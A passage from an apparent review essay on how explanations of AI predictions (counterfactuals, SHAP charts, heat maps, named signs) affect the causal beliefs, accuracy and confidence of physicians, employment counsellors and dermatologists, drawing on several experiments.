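Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. The first, whether they would expect people with the factor to have higher salaries, measured belief that the factor is correlated with salary. The second, whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor in the hope of raising his salary, measured belief that it causes higher salaries. Someone can sensibly give the penthouse a high score on the first question and a low score on the second.

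The counterfactuals raised recommendations above those of both other groups (p < 0.001 for each comparison), while the prediction alone had no detectable effect (p = 0.74). People who knew about the AI's prediction expected the factors to correlate with higher salaries more than the control group did, but adding counterfactuals made no significant further difference. The explanations therefore made people more willing to recommend a plant without noticeably changing how well they thought plants predicted salaries.

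The shift was small, with participants' group accounting for about 3% of the variation in their answers (η² = 0.03). The shift appeared for most factors but not for education or sector of employment, which people already believed in and which had less room to rise on a scale that stopped at 100. Participants' common sense did not fully prevent the shift. They gave the plant low scores in every group, but still gave it higher ones after reading the counterfactual.

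The experiment cannot separate the effect of the "if" wording from the effect of the information it gave. The explanation group learned that changing any one factor would have changed the system's output, while the group with only a prediction did not know how much each factor mattered. The experiment also did not test feature attributions, which might mislead people just as much when shown as a bar chart.

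The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants, half of whom also read a warning at the start and again before answering the questions. The warning explained that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it. For those who saw counterfactuals, it added that the explanations were about correlations too.

Without the warning, counterfactuals again raised the recommendations. The warning lowered recommendations among people who saw counterfactuals (p = 0.01), to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. But in this experiment the prediction alone had also raised recommendations above the control group's (p = 0.02), and the warning did not significantly reduce that increase. The warning seems to have removed the effect the explanation added, but some unjustified causal belief may have remained from the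 prediction itself.

Counterfactuals had no consistent effect on confidence. In the first experiment, people who saw them were less confident than the control group in their judgements about correlation, and in the second they were about as confident. This doesn't fit the prediction that reading reasons makes people surer, although participants were rating their confidence in a correlation, not a diagnosis.

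CHAI expects clinicians to cope once they understand the danger, since they are used to subtle distinctions. The warning experiment gives that view some support, but its participants saw the warning minutes before they answered, whereas a physician might see one during training and then read displays for years. Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as large an effect in subjects people know less well. That would be a concern for a doctor considering an unfamiliar drug, but they did not test it. The experiments also did not test causal overattribution, in which a reader gives one displayed feature too much weight and neglects others. An employment-service experiment discussed later addresses that problem.

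### Sixty patients with a made-up disease

A physician who forms a false causal belief might correct it by watching what happens to her patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested how well physicians learn from such evidence when it contradicts an AI. The 223 participants were recruited online and said they worked as doctors, most commonly in general medicine.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw only this label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had healed. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

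The labels had no bearing on whether patients healed. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients healed with the drug and 20% without it. The researchers defined effectiveness as the difference between the two rates, so the right answer was 50 for both types. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% healed with or without the drug, so the right answer was zero.

| | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Right answer |
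|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled "high sensitivity" and believed that it worked better for them. Their ratings hardly depended on whether the drug worked, with a useless drug rated only two to four points lower than an effective one. In both experiments 70% of treated patients healed, so the physicians may have paid attention mainly to those patients and too little to the ones who healed without treatment.

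The label also affected what evidence physicians saw. In the second experiment, physicians treated an average of about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and would have seen about 16 of those they treated heal. They treated only 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and would have seen about eight heal. The healing rates were the same, but physicians would have seen twice as many recoveries after treatment in the group the AI had led them to expect would benefit. Physicians in this experiment who gave more doses to either type of patient also tended to rate the drug as more effective for that type.

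Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable reading, in which physicians who knew nothing about the disease sensibly deferred to a system they assumed someone had validated. This reading is somewhat convincing for the "high sensitivity" patients in the first experiment, because the average physician left only about three of them untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. It is much less convincing for the "low sensitivity" patients in the second experiment. The average physician treated 11 of these and left 19 untreated, and healing was equally likely with or without the drug, yet the average rating was 47.

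In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability was significantly related to how they gave the drug. After 60 patients, they still rated the system's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

These experiments tested labels that implied a recommendation but included no explanations, so they cannot show whether a chart of influential features would have made the physicians more or less critical. They also had no comparison group that received the same labels from a human source. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern in anonymous internet users given labels that were not explicitly attributed to AI, so the error may have little to do with AI in particular. In practice, doctors also know a patient's history, other illnesses and course of disease, which the researchers deliberately left out.

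The results are still relevant to the physician with the steroid. Despite their medical training, doctors were not good at learning a drug's effect from a series of outcomes when a label had told them what to expect. If a display convinces her that the steroid is dangerous, she may start giving it only to patients who are nearly beyond help. Most of them will die, and their deaths will seem to her to confirm that the steroid is dangerous.

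### Which explanations physicians want, and how they use them

Clinicians often ask for causal explanations, which name what produced an illness, and may also want mechanistic ones, which describe the steps from cause to effect. A news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a study that gave physicians and stand-ins for patients a clinical scenario. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, and the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. The report is a secondhand summary, so it is weak evidence for a general preference among physicians.

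A student thesis, *Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kazokas, 2024), suggests something similar. In a case of low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, doctors preferred brief causal explanations, while patients preferred long mechanistic ones. Doctors were less satisfied overall, and their open answers focused on background knowledge and other possible diagnoses.

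Keeping an explanation brief may not mean limiting it to a single cause. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites earlier work in which medical doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes. Lombrozo's students, by contrast, mostly chose one disease over two. The 2025 paper also reports that counterfactuals can improve people's understanding without making them more satisfied, which is another reason to distinguish what people prefer from what helps them.

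An explanation may also appeal to clinicians because it agrees with them. In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor found one method more sensible because it fitted what the doctor already believed. Another senior doctor said they would reconsider a decision if the AI gave a plausible explanation for a different one. Being willing to reconsider is a better reason to want an explanation, but plausibility is a poor test of whether the decision should change.

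Information about mechanisms could have a large effect on treatment, so mistakes in it can be harmful. If the physician reads that steroids calm the inflammation damaging the man's lungs, she has a reason to continue them, but if she reads that they weaken his defences against infection, she has a reason to stop. Both mechanisms are real, and she can't tell from either one which effect is larger in this patient. A language model could write either explanation fluently, regardless of what had produced the predicted risk.

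Clinicians can also draw conclusions about treatment from a prediction that includes no mechanism. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a clinician who already planned to give fluids first became more confident in that plan after seeing a prediction that the patient would not need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Whether the prediction supported the plan depends on how doctors had treated the patients in the training data. If most patients who avoided vasopressors did so because they got fluids early, the prediction depended on the same treatment that the clinician was deciding on.

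In the same study, clinicians also saw predictions that depended on the treatment plan, which are closer to what they need when choosing between treatments. These predictions could make clinicians more confident. Plain risk predictions and information about what their peers had done could do the same, so reassurance evidently does not require causal information. In many other cases, clinicians agreed with the AI's information but said it had not influenced their decision, so agreement with a display is weak evidence that the display changed a treatment.

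### Building the explanation on a causal model

In *Explainable AI in healthcare to explain to predict or to describe* (2025), Carriero, de Hond and colleagues argue that many people who want explanations of medical AI want causal ones, which current methods often cannot provide. An obvious remedy is to base the explanation on a causal model of the patient, which has a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects, and estimates of how strong those effects are. Tešić and Hahn note that some researchers have built causal relationships into counterfactual explanations, but that the vast majority of algorithms that produce these explanations ignore causal relationships.

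For the steroid, the diagram would have an arrow from severity to the steroid, because doctors treat the sicker patients, and arrows from both severity and the steroid to death. To estimate what the drug does, one takes the death rates within each severity group and weights them by the size of the group. Of the 1,000 patients, 20% were gravely ill:

risk if everyone gets the steroid = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 12%

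risk if no one gets it = 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 5% = 19%

The steroid now lowers the risk by seven points on average, whereas the original model's risk estimate was 32 points higher with the steroid than without it. For a gravely ill man, the explanation could truthfully be "Without the steroid, his risk of dying would rise from 50% to 75%," a conditional statement that a doctor can act on.

The calculation depends on the arrows being right. Suppose the records measured severity three days after treatment began, and the steroid had made some patients gravely ill by letting in other infections. The arrow would then point from the steroid to severity. Comparing patients within each severity group would hide this harm and make the steroid look protective. If treated and untreated patients did not otherwise differ, the bottom row would give the right answer after all, and the steroid would raise the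 risk of death by 32 points.

Both diagrams fit the table equally well, but one supports giving the drug and the other supports stopping it. Choosing between them requires knowing when the ward measured severity and why its doctors prescribed the steroid. More patients of the same kind or a more accurate predictive model would not help. Even with that knowledge, something the doctors noticed at the bedside but nobody recorded, such as frailty, may have affected both the prescription and the outcome. A randomized trial avoids that problem because chance decides who gets the drug.

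A causal model is therefore most justified where trials of the treatment already exist. It can then help apply their results to a particular patient, although that requires further assumptions about how similar the patient is to the people in the trials. Without trials, the model depends on expert judgement and on records like those in the table. It may still be better than a predictive model that clinicians interpret causally anyway, because they can at least see and criticise its assumptions. But if an arrow in the model is wrong, the system will explicitly present clinicians with the kind of false causal claim that Tešić and Hahn's participants inferred for themselves, and a warning that the model shows only correlations would not apply.

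If one model produces the 40.5% and developers attach a separate causal diagram to it, the diagram may be right about the patient but unfaithful as an explanation, because it has no connection with the output. A tool such as ReX has the opposite limitation, since its causal claims are only about the model. To get an explanation that is both faithful and about the patient, developers would have to compute the recommendation from the causal model itself. They might lose some predictive accuracy, because a marker like the steroid is so useful for prediction.

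That loss may not be worth accepting for a score meant only to show which patients need watching. The designers could keep the predictive model and list treatments separately from the patient's symptoms and test results, with a note that doctors on the ward give this steroid mostly to patients who are getting worse. The note would be more specific than the warning in Tešić and Hahn's experiment, and the doctors could check it against their own prescribing. Someone would still need to test whether the note stops them from withdrawing the drug.

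## When an explanation contradicts the user's own belief

The people who advised Tom on his salary had little reason to hold firm views about office plants, but doctors and caseworkers usually have views about the inputs on their screens, and explanations sometimes contradict them. In a field experiment at an employment service, such contradictions made decisions worse, although designers might welcome them because they could expose a mistake by either the model or the user.

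### Two beliefs about one feature

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) suggests how this could happen. A person who has to predict something already believes that certain features go with certain outcomes. Someone who judges loan applications, for instance, may expect people with low incomes to default. As she sees the model's predictions, she also forms a belief about how the model relates features to outcomes. Both beliefs tend to be simple, involving only a few features even if the model uses dozens, and they sometimes contradict each other.

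Without an explanation, a clinician may notice only that a prediction surprises her. A feature attribution shows her which feature is behind the surprise. According to Wan and colleagues, she then concentrates on that feature and pays less attention to others she would have considered, which results in causal overattribution. Dealing with the conflict also takes mental effort, which may harm the decision further.

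Suppose the physician in Pavia considers C-reactive protein a poor guide in old patients, and the display gives it 12 points. She might focus on those 12 points and send the man home without reconsidering his trouble breathing, which she and the model both count as a reason to admit him.

This account explains why the same doctor may accept one recommendation and reject the next. A disagreement over a particular feature arises only for some patients, and general trust in a system changes too slowly to explain the difference.

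The developers' choice of model inputs can also affect whether a user sees a conflict. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, point out that a feature's Shapley value shrinks when the model includes another feature closely correlated with it. If the screen shows only six features, the disputed one may drop off the list, leaving the user nothing to object to, even though the model's predictions may have hardly changed.

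### The employment-service experiment

The experiment took place in the public employment service of a European Union country. Its counsellors must assess how likely each newly registered person is to become long-term unemployed, meaning involuntarily out of work for at least a year. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors in six job centres made this assessment using a model with 95 inputs, trained on historical records.

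The researchers randomly assigned three centres, with 79 counsellors, to receive SHAP explanations and three, with 77 counsellors, to a control group. Every counsellor saw a low, medium or high risk rating and the score behind it. The SHAP group also saw six features. For a high rating, these were the six that had raised the risk most, and for a medium rating, they were three that had raised it and three that had lowered it.

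Each counsellor then kept or replaced the rating and reported their confidence in the final assessment on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed. They could therefore compare the assessments with actual outcomes, which are a better standard than the earlier human decision used in the Pavia study.

Wan and colleagues analysed behaviour in the control group, where explanations could not have influenced anyone, to find a feature on which counsellors and the model disagreed. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. One regression identified the features that were associated with a high rating from the model, including a social integration subsidy (coefficient 1.163), being over 56 (0.518) and a college education (0.127).

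Another regression identified the features associated with counsellors changing the rating. College education had the largest coefficient for moving the rating down, at 0.464, followed by having a personal employment plan, at 0.196. The coefficient of college education for moving the rating up was −0.389. Wan and colleagues concluded that a degree raised the model's estimate of risk, while counsellors believed that a degree lowered the risk. College education was the only feature on which they identified such a conflict.

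### Lower accuracy when the degree was on the screen

The main results cover 5,728 cases where the model gave a high rating. Wan and colleagues compared cases where the six displayed features included college education with cases where they didn't. For the control group, they used the features the display would have shown.

Counsellors who saw SHAP explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the control group in cases where college education was not on the list. When college education was on the list, the gap was 10.4 points larger (coefficient −0.104, standard error 0.030), or about 14 points.

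The drop was concentrated in cases where the counsellor changed the rating. From "high" she could only go down. The extra loss for those cases was 16.6 points (standard error 5.8), while the loss for ratings she kept was smaller and not statistically significant. Adding up the regression coefficients gives the following differences between counsellors with SHAP and those without it:

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
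|---|---|---|
| Kept the high rating, college education not displayed | −2 points | −0.01 |
| Kept the high rating, college education displayed | −7 points | +0.17 |
| Lowered the rating, college education not displayed | +2 points | +0.10 |
| Lowered the rating, college education displayed | −19 points | −0.06 |

Including college education in the display raised confidence by 0.17 when counsellors kept the rating and lowered it by 0.16 when they changed it. The drop is reasonable, since decisions to change the rating had become much less accurate. But counsellors who kept the rating felt surer without having become more accurate. In 2022, Wan and colleagues had also found higher relative confidence when an explanation listed features that counsellors treated as strong causes. A confident counsellor may therefore have seen an explanation that either matched or contradicted her beliefs.

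The control group's coefficients suggest that counsellors had some ability to pick out the graduates whom the model had rated too high, perhaps because they usually met people in person at registration. When counsellors without SHAP lowered a high rating, they were about 27 points more accurate if the display would have included college education than if it wouldn't. For ratings they kept, there was almost no difference. If the model had simply been bad at judging graduates, the kept ratings should have been less accurate for graduates too. Among counsellors who saw SHAP, the 27-point advantage shrank to about five, so the explanations may have disrupted this ability.

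This pattern fits causal overattribution quite well. A counsellor without an explanation might lower the rating because of how a graduate came across, while one who sees "college education" listed as a risk might lower it because she thinks degrees help people find jobs. But these figures are sums of several uncertain coefficients, so they are a reason to test the idea rather than proof of it.

### Why the result is less certain than it looks

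With six centres, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that get explanations. Swapping the two groups would reverse the difference without changing its size, so a two-sided test that relies only on the random assignment cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. Wan and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the main coefficient, but mention no correction for cases from the same centre tending to be alike.

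A centre whose counsellors are generally worse will be worse whether or not the screen shows college education, so the design cancels out that difference. It doesn't cancel out differences that affect only graduates. For example, the experiment ran into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and graduates' chances of finding work may have changed differently in different towns. The regressions adjust for changes over time that all the centres shared, but not for changes that differed between towns.

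The counsellors' belief is also inferred. A counsellor who lowers a graduate's rating may agree that a degree raises the risk but think the model exaggerates how much. Since a high rating can only go down, any feature common among high ratings will also tend to be linked to downward changes, even if counsellors change ratings at random. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the subsidy predicted high ratings much more strongly than a degree did but isn't among the features linked to counsellors' changes.

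The belief and the explanation may not have contradicted each other. "A degree helps people find work" is a claim about causes. The model predicts that, among people registered as unemployed who are alike in other respects, those with a degree are more likely to stay unemployed. Both could be true if, say, graduates wait longer for a job that suits them. A counsellor who lowers the rating because degrees are useful assumes that whatever helps people find work must also predict that they will find it. A doctor who stops the steroid because it predicts death also confuses prediction with cause, by assuming that the steroid contributes to the deaths.

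Splitting the cases by whether counsellors changed the rating is also a problem, because they made that choice after seeing the explanation. It may have prompted them to lower more ratings, including in doubtful cases. The average accuracy of lowered ratings would then fall even if counsellors judged the clear cases as well as before. The overall ten-point loss doesn't depend on this split, so it is the more reliable result.

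The researchers also did not measure attention. A counsellor who saw the model count a degree against someone might have decided that the model was absurd and ignored it from then on, which would be a loss of trust rather than overattribution. Counsellors in both groups also had to look at an older model's assessment, so a few may have been reacting to a disagreement between the two models. Asking counsellors directly what they believe would settle some of this. *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), a field experiment in unemployment insurance registered in June 2026, at least studies such beliefs.

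The experiment is decent evidence that an explanation can make experienced users less accurate by showing them something they dispute. It is weaker evidence about why this happens or how large the effect is. It involved only one feature and one employment service, and none of the participants were clinicians.

### Intensive-care clinicians and a sepsis model

Clinicians faced disagreements of this kind in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). The participants were 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American academic hospital system: 15 attending physicians, six advanced practice providers and three fellows. They had to decide whether patients with sepsis should get more or less intravenous fluid and vasopressor.

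The recommendations came from a version of the AI Clinician, a sepsis model. It sorts patients into 750 states by vital signs and laboratory values. For each state, it selects the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses associated with the best survival in past records.

Each clinician treated four patients, drawn from real records, while thinking aloud. The patients came in random order, but the displays always came in the same order:

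1. no recommendation
2. a recommendation in words
3. the recommendation with a SHAP chart
4. the recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the model's estimate and coloured by how often clinicians had chosen each

The researchers deliberately chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

Clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart than when it came in words alone. They also said it gave them more confidence. But they followed it no more often, choosing the recommended treatment in about 42% of cases with every display, compared with 33% when they weren't shown the recommendation. They also found cases harder with the chart of alternatives than with no AI. These comparisons are less certain because the displays came in a fixed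 order, so clinicians had had more practice by the later ones.

From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four ways of dealing with the recommendations:

- Seven clinicians ignored them. They decided from their own assessment, though some felt more or less sure after seeing that the model's recommendation agreed or disagreed with it.
- Two relied on them, in that they accepted at least part of the recommendation for every patient.
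- Three considered each recommendation as a whole, and either adopted it, mostly when they were unsure themselves, or dismissed it.
- Twelve negotiated. They accepted some parts and rejected or postponed others, for example by giving fluids first and keeping the vasopressor in reserve.

These patterns did not seem to follow seniority, and both clinicians who relied on the recommendations were attending physicians. Negotiators rated the recommendations as more useful than the others did (4.6 versus 2.8 out of 7), but the recommendations had no influence on half of the negotiators' decisions.

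Some physicians' remarks fit the account of conflicting beliefs. One attending physician had assumed that a recommendation depended on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart. But the chart listed blood urea nitrogen, a waste product the kidneys clear, and the physician reported spending extra mental energy guessing where the recommendation came from. Another couldn't see why a low urea value would favour fluids over vasopressors, and decided against the recommendation.

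No one could have answered that question from the chart, because the SHAP values explained only why the model had put the patient in a particular state, not why it recommended a particular treatment for patients in that state. The physician may have been right to reject the recommendation, but the chart was no evidence against it. Some conflicts arise because the explanation is about something other than what the reader wants to know.

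It is unknown whether negotiating improved treatment, because nobody could say which treatment was right. Decisions matched the choice that most of the attending physicians had made unaided 63% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from that choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. The AI may therefore have moved clinicians away from the usual treatment without moving them to the one it recommended, although these differences were not statistically significant.

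Negotiation gives clinicians an option that the employment counsellors lacked. A counsellor who objected to the role of the degree could only lower the rating or leave it, whereas a doctor can accept the fluids and wait two hours before deciding on the vasopressor. A mistaken objection may therefore do less harm in intensive care than in an emergency room, where the physician must admit the man or send him home.

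### Explanations that disagree with each other

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, so at most one matches the clinician's own reasoning. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* presented this situation to seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. They considered a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger a hospital's early-warning score.

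For each of two patients, the clinicians saw two three-factor lists, each produced by a different method. One patient's lists differed sharply, and only one included the vital sign that had set off the alarm. The other patient's lists both included the vital sign behind the alarm but ranked it differently.

Most of the clinicians did not mind an explanation that contradicted their own belief, as long as the alert was correct. One senior doctor remarked that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Some said they would check on the patient whatever the explanation was. But they did care whether explanations agreed with their own thinking, and 12 of the 14 linked this agreement to trust. A senior doctor said that information out of context could be enough to cause doubt.

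This tolerance is hard to apply to real work because *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* used only correct predictions. On a ward, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is correct, and a list that leaves out the alarming vital sign might be a useful warning. The researchers left the study of plausible predictions that conflict with the clinician's expectations to future work.

Agreement may also reassure people when it is unrelated to accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested lay people judging used cars with AI advice that combined several kinds of data. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not its parts agreed, yet agreement reassured the participants. They never learned how accurate the advice had been, so they couldn't discover that agreement didn't indicate accuracy. Clinicians might do better, but those interviews can't establish that.

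### "What did I miss?"

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the development of a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Over 18 months, three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital used the model with nine infants. They saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment, so they already had a judgement to compare it with.

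The developers expected the clinicians to ask how the model worked, but they didn't. The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the model's estimate was 1%. A specialist asked to see what the model had "seen" in the video, to find out whether she and the model were thinking alike.

The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves. One replayed ten seconds of video three times, pointing at the infant's movements, until her colleagues agreed they saw the sign too. The developers responded with a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second stretch of video. When the third infant's graph rose near the end, the clinicians watched that part again and noticed a clenched fist. They knew this can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little by itself.

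The clinicians had judged infant 8's risk of cerebral palsy to be low, but the model put it at 76%. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and scored the infant's movements with a standard assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues present this as a success for trust in the model. The disagreement did lead to more careful thought, but it was the only large one among nine infants. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one to two years old, and about nine in ten infants in such screening do not have the condition. The extra attention to infant 8 could have been a response to a false alarm.

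With the graph, the specialist could go back to a piece of video that she was trained to judge and check whether it showed a sign. A counsellor who sees "college education" on the display has nothing to re-examine, because the only dispute is over how much the degree matters.

### When the clinician knows something the model does not

Wan and colleagues accept that conflict can improve decisions when the user has useful information that the model lacks. They add that an organisation can't tell in advance whether conflict will help or harm. That is true of each case, but we can still say something about which kinds of disagreement deserve more weight.

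For the man in Pavia, the model's 78% for "Hospital" means odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of admission. Suppose his physician examines his foot and finds gout, which would explain the high C-reactive protein. Suppose also that among patients who look the same to the model, this finding is five times as common in those who can safely go home as in those who need a bed. She should divide the odds by five:

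3.5 / 5 = 0.7, or a probability of about 41%

The finding is enough to reverse the recommendation. The explanation helps her here because its bar for C-reactive protein shows that the model used a value she now has reason to discount.

She should not make the same adjustment for his normal white cell count, even if she thinks it is strong evidence against pneumonia. The model has already lowered its estimate because of that count, so lowering it again would count the same evidence twice. She would need a reason to think the model gives the count the wrong weight, and a general impression from her own patients is usually weaker evidence about the right weight than thousands of records. The same applies to a degree, which the employment model had as an input.

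The counsellors may have known other things that the model did not. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information. This is consistent with how accurate the control group's changes for graduates were. An explanation that draws a counsellor's attention from the person in front of her to a line about education could keep her from using that information.

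Clinicians often have more information beyond the model's data than counsellors do. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would next gather information at the bedside. If one of them disagreed with the model about fluids, they would raise the patient's legs, which shows whether more fluid is likely to help, and use ultrasound. Others wanted to see how ill the patient looked. They couldn't do any of this in the study, where they had roughly the same data as the model, so the experiment didn't test their objections in the situation where they would have been most useful.

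A short list of influential features doesn't show a clinician which of her observations the model lacked, because an input can affect the output without appearing on the list. Designers could separately show what the model has no data on, such as old X-rays or the state of the patient's feet. The physician would then know that her discovery of gout was new evidence, but she still couldn't enter it and get a revised recommendation. Wan and colleagues argue that communication between user and system has to go in both directions.

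## Heat maps, similar cases and highlighted features

The specialist in Norway could return to the part of the video where an infant's estimated risk rose and judge the movements herself. A heat map similarly directs a clinician trained to read images to one part of an image, but it shows only which region influenced the model, not what the model detected there.

### Two moles with the same heat map

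Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. An AI model classifies the mole as melanoma, and the heat map marks its lower left edge in red. She finds thick, branching lines there, a recognised sign of melanoma. She cuts the mole out, and the laboratory confirms the diagnosis.

The next patient's mole gets the same recommendation, with a red patch in the same place. The mole's edge also looks a little irregular, and beside it is an ink line that a surgeon drew to mark the spot. This mole is harmless, but the ink raised the model's output. Surgeons draw on moles that worry them, so the model learned during training to associate ink with worrying moles.

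On both images, the dermatologist could see that the patch lay on the mole and contained something suspicious. She couldn't tell whether the irregular edge or the ink had raised the output for the second mole, because the patch covered both. She also couldn't tell whether the branching lines had affected the output for the first.

A dermatologist who finds a relevant sign in the area highlighted by a heat map will assume that the model relied on it, so the heat map can confirm whatever she already thinks. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem the interpretability gap.

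A patch that lies wholly on something irrelevant, such as a ruler next to the mole, is more informative because it gives her a reason to doubt the model. The recommendation can still be right, though, as with the eyeball in CHAI's brain scan. When a model misses something, there may be no patch at all. qER, a tool for head scans that Novak (2026) describes, marks each abnormality it detects. If it detects none of its target abnormalities, it reports only that it found none, so if it has missed a bleed, she has no marked region to inspect.

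Similar cases give the dermatologist more to check. If the screen shows five earlier moles with their laboratory results, she has facts about real patients and can judge whether those moles look like the one in front of her. She still can't see why the system selected them, and it may have done so because all five had ink beside them.

Chanda and colleagues tried to address this problem by having the model name what it detected. They trained it on 3,611 images in which 14 dermatologists had marked and named the signs behind their diagnoses. The display lists signs such as "thick branched lines" and outlines each one on the image. The model classifies a mole as a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs. For the inked mole, the dermatologist could look for the lines and find that they weren't there.

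### Two experiments with melanoma

The 2024 study tested this display on 116 clinicians in three phases. The clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles first on their own, then with the model's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and its explanation. The main outcome was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless moles that a clinician classifies correctly.

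The recommendation raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation brought it to 73.2%, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the recommendation alone and 34 did worse. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses nevertheless rose by about 12%, and their trust in the model's decisions by about 18%.

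They also agreed with the model more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points, to 67.9%. Agreement with right recommendations must have risen by less than the overall 2.4 points, so discernment fell slightly. The increase for wrong recommendations was not statistically significant, so the explanation may have done no harm. But it evidently did not help clinicians catch mistakes, even though it included signs they could look for.

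A second experiment had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each while software or a wearable device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the recommendation alone and 82.7% when an explanation was added (p = 0.013). With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The average gain of 2.8 percentage points amounts to slightly less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

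Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a gain and the earlier one didn't. The new display showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, whereas the old one showed all of them, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after every image. The model was also somewhat more accurate.

The order of the phases may also have contributed to the gain. The explanation phase always came second, at least two weeks after the first, and the dermatologists saw the same 16 images in the same order. Nobody told them that the images were the same, and Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors seldom remember medical images. But the dermatologists could still have become more practised at the task or more careful. The study had no group that saw the recommendation alone both times, so it is unclear how much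 of the gain came from practice or greater care.

The published figures also show where the gain came from for the 25 dermatologists who wore the eye-tracking device. They made 400 diagnoses in each phase. About 336 were correct with the recommendation alone and 345 with the explanation, and the number that agreed with the model rose from 342 to 355. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, these totals imply that the dermatologists accepted 11 more correct recommendations and two more wrong ones. They became more accurate by agreeing more with a good model, as the users of explanation A did in the invented example. The gain in this small group was not significant (p = 0.31), and the same calculation isn't possible for the other dermatologists.

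In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists' eyes rested on more points when they disagreed with the model. With the recommendation alone, the average was 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With the explanation, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. These higher averages may mean that they were checking the model's reasons, but there was also more on the screen to look at, and eye movements can't show what anyone concluded.

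In the new model, the diagnosis was also less closely tied to the explanation. The 2024 version diagnosed melanoma when it found two melanoma signs. To improve accuracy, Chanda and colleagues gave the new model a separate output for the diagnosis and trained that output partly on images without marked signs. Both outputs come from the same network, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the listed signs. If a dermatologist finds that a listed sign is absent, this is therefore weaker evidence against the diagnosis than it would have been in 2024.

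### A heat map that exposes the mistake

The older experiments on confidence did not show whether people would catch an error that was visible in an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such errors in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study in *JAMA*. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

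Some recommendations came from a sound model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The heat maps for biased recommendations highlighted irrelevant areas, such as bone instead of lung.

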